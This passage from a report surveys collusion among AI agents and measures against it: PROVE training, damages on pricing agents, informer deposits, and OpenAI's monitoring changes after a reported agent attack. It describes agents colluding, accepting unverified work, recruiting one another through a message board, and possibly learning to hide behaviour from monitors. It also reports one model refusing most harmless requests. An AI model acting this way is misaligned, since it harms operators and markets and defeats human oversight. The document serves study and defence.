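The final test used ten new sequences of ten episodes each. The first two rows below come from the version of the game where the log never fits through the channel. The other rows include a version where it does.

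| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted unverified work | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Faulty work that agents rejected | 25.0% | 70.4% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

Ten other models colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same sequences. None of them had trained on this game, so the comparison doesn't show that the small Qwen model is more trustworthy in general. The results do suggest that using a more capable model doesn't prevent collusion, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes.

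The training still reduced collusion when a rule was reworded or the message limit was halved or doubled. Under these changes, the trained model colluded in fewer than 2% of episodes, compared with at least 40% for the untrained model. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted unverified work in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%.

However, the 1% figure overstates how well the method works, because it comes from games in which the right answer is always to reject. When complete logs could get through, 33% of the trained model's verdicts still accepted work without a complete log, down from 47.5%. Some of these agents had received the log in a slightly different format, but the share was still 21% under a more lenient check.

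PROVE also needs a check outside the agents' control to confirm that the evidence has arrived. Software can confirm that a program passed its tests, but no document proves that a price is competitive, so the method would be hard to use against a cartel. Luo and colleagues tested only pairs of agents in one kind of game.

### Fines, deposits and informers

Economic measures change the model's payoffs rather than the model itself. In the repeated-game condition, a fine lowers the value of colluding, so only more patient agents will keep colluding.

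Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three measures in the two-firm market that Fish and colleagues had used, with DeepSeek-V3.1 setting the prices. The first was a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. The second took damages out of each firm's profit:

profit − φX,

where X is the overcharge the firm has built up over time and φ is the chance of detection, which rises with prices. The agents saw only their reduced profit, not the formula. Garra chose damages because, in the economic model behind the experiment, a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel settles on. The third measure was a new seller that set random prices around the competitive level.

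The table shows the results for the prompt that put profit first. An index of 0 means competitive prices and 1 means monopoly prices.

| Measure | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The last index uses a different baseline because a third seller lowers the competitive price. The average price did fall, from 1.73 to 1.33. The ranking is tentative because it is based on seven runs of one model.

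The simulated regulator also knew the exact competitive price, which a real one would not. Reminding agents in the prompt that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales had a larger effect than the damages did. Agents given this one-sentence reminder had an index of −0.17 without any regulation. A competition authority could ask to see firms' prompts, even though it can't write them.

Garra's hidden damages worked better than Cahyono's unexplained penalty, which barely changed the behaviour of two of the three models. One possible reason is that Cahyono's penalty began only after the agents had a history of successful collusion.

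Another approach is to pay colluders to betray one another. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed such a scheme for robots, vehicles and other agents that act in the physical world. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. A colluder that reports its partners before they do any damage receives their deposits, while an agent that makes a false accusation loses money.

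If each of n colluders expects to gain G, the deposit D must be large enough that reporting pays at least as well:

D ≥ G/(n − 1).

If colluders took over all of a system's 100 tasks, each worth $10 in profit, two colluders would gain $500 each. An informer would collect the other's deposit, so the deposit must be at least $500. Five colluders would gain $200 each, but an informer would collect four deposits, so $50 per deposit is enough. Larger coalitions can therefore be broken up with smaller deposits. Liu and colleagues recommend setting the deposit for the two-agent case, but their final formula leaves out what colluders save by skipping work, so the true minimum could be higher.

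Colluders could respond by demanding deposits from one another, which an informer would forfeit. The scheme counters this with signatures that prove a report came from a member of the group without revealing which one. The signatures can't protect an informer with only one partner, because the partner knows that it didn't send the report.

In simulations and tests with physical machines, Liu and colleagues found that coalitions broke up and the system performed about as well as it did without collusion. But the system's manager still has to check each report by watching whether the accused agents do what the informer predicted. An informer would also have little to report about pricing agents that never made an agreement.

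Some agents may tell an auditor the truth without a bribe, as those in Cahyono's game did. In the attack on Hugging Face, a reporting channel might have helped more than a reward, because one agent noted that it had no user to notify.

### OpenAI's changes after the attack

In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter containment and changes to training, monitoring and incident response. It is making wider use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and setting thresholds at which staff must step in during a training run. It is also expanding multi-agent training to make agents "adversarially robust over non-verified channels". In practice, this means an agent should not act on requests it finds on an improvised message board.

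This addresses only part of what happened in July. In the sample Wijk and colleagues examined, most attackers did not cite an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining. An agent that ignored every instruction on the board could still have copied the methods it found there.

OpenAI's new rules for staff may matter more. Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The staff on duty then have another 30 minutes to establish whether a serious alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't show that it is. In June, by contrast, on-call staff let the test continue after an alarm.

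OpenAI also tested a tool from its coding product that has a second model review risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both this result and OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm a day early are based on agents that had no reason to evade the new systems. Neither measures whether retrained agents are harder to recruit.

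*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), advises developers to keep monitors' scores out of the training reward, because agents may otherwise learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up.

### Deference and stubbornness

An agent that readily accepts work from others is useful in a team but also easy to recruit. OpenAI believes that its training for teamwork had this side effect.

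Security engineers call a related weakness the confused deputy. An agent that lacks permission to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies because it assumes somebody authorised the request. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because training rarely teaches the models to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt.

Agents that hold firmly to their own goals cause different problems. When Anthropic's agents competed for a system with limited bandwidth, they flooded it with so many requests that almost none got through. In the simulated chemistry laboratory, warnings about malicious messages led one model to refuse most harmless requests. An agent that distrusts its teammates might also ignore an honest teammate's warning, even though such warnings could sharply reduce cheating in Vaid's experiments.

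An agent that holds firmly to a rule may also resist correction. Over the ten test sequences, PROVE's trained agents received feedback 164 times that a rejection was wrong, and they accepted unverified work in the next episode only 4% of the time, compared with 58% for the untrained model. This behaviour is right when the operator's rule matters more than the score, but it would be a fault if the rule were a mistake. Luo and colleagues tested rewording the rule but not relaxing it, so it is uncertain how readily a trained agent would adapt if the operator relaxed the rule.

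A possible compromise is to make deference depend on who is asking. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents check their principal's current instructions before every sensitive action. In their example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check would have let the company correct the agent without making it more obedient to the seller.

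Refusing input from other agents works for orders but not for information. A purchasing agent should refuse a sales agent's instruction to raise its limit, but it should listen when the same agent reports a delay. An attacker can exploit this by reporting a delay that doesn't exist.

### Three tiers of control

A company can retrain only its own agents. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, sort systems of agents by how much governance their owners share.

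| Tier | Example | What the owner can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A software company's thirty coding agents | Have people review every action, or easily trace a fault through many handovers |
| Several organisations under shared rules | The box market, if every firm accepts the operator's terms | Inspect, test or stop other firms' agents, or reverse a completed deal alone |
| Open environment | Agents that meet on the public internet | Rely on common rules, or know who is behind another agent |

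In the first tier, the organisation still has authority over everything and mainly lacks the time and information to use it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an official summary of the report, gives an example. One agent hallucinated a contact list, and another created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The rest of the group concluded that the file was corrupted and spent all their effort trying to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

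In the second tier, firms can regain some control by agreeing to sign records of their own agents' actions, contribute them to a shared log, and require a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. In an open environment, nobody can impose such terms. Technical standards exist for giving agents verifiable identities, but no widely trusted body issues those identities. Firms can restrict their own agents tightly or deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

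A system can change tier without anyone deciding that it should. A customer-service agent built to talk to people starts dealing with outside agents as soon as a customer sends one. OpenAI's agents began in the first tier and entered the third when they reached the internet.

The framework helps identify who could act on a problem. It maps risks and possible controls but does not test them. Reid and colleagues draw on other people's experiments and make no policy recommendations.

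### Who is answerable

Suppose a box maker can survive 150 cancelled orders a week, and the agents of three food companies each cancel 100 in the same week. The box maker fails. Any two of the agents would have caused the failure with their 200 cancellations, so each company can argue that its own agent made no difference.

Better records can't settle this dispute, because there is no decisive step to find and responsibility can only belong to the participants together. Reid and colleagues distinguish it from cases in which the log is incomplete, or is complete but the decisive step is hard to find.

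They suggest assigning accountability to a named owner or role in advance, instead of searching for a culprit afterwards. For example, the box market's terms could make firms share such losses in proportion to their cancelled orders, so each of the three would pay a third. Someone has to be answerable for each agent, because dismissing or suing an agent wouldn't deter it.

When one company owns all the agents, it is the natural party to hold responsible, even if nobody there chose the target. The hardest cases are in open environments, where a victim may be unable to trace an agent to any owner. An agent may also keep running after its task has ended or the company that used it has closed. Reid and colleagues leave open whether the law should ever treat such agents as legal persons.

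Anyone who tries to stop a cascade faces the same uncertainty. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices collapse, but no equivalent exists for agents spread over many platforms. An operator that paused all of them would also interrupt honest businesses, and its legal protection for doing so is unclear.

### Reporting and testing groups of agents

It is unclear whether most existing rules cover groups of agents. According to Reid and colleagues, many regulations rest on general principles, and nobody has yet worked out how to apply them to agents' conduct. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies to log the full chain of their agents' actions, but one company's log doesn't record what another company's agents did.

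A group failure can go unreported if the duty to report incidents applies to each company separately. In the box maker example, each food company would see only 100 cancelled orders, which hardly look like an incident. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database record only harms that have become known, and companies have a reputational reason to keep quiet about failures they catch internally. Reid and colleagues propose that firms in a shared system agree to report incidents to one another, and that the system's operator look for patterns across all of them.

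Testing has a similar gap. A company can test its own agents together, but it can't put a competitor's agents in its laboratory. It can build imitations, but they are only as accurate as its guesses about the originals. Even with full cooperation, the number of combinations grows quickly. If ten firms each have three versions of an agent in use, there are 59,049 possible groups with one agent from each firm, and each group would need several runs because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs. The results also go out of date when a firm changes its model.

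Reid and colleagues recommend creating shared test environments and making participation a condition of joining the market. Firms may be reluctant to pay for such tests or reveal their agents' weaknesses if their competitors don't have to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has called for minimum standards that are "enforced uniformly and fairly", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Uniform enforcement would remove the advantage of staying out, but on an open network somebody would first have to find out whose agents are on it.
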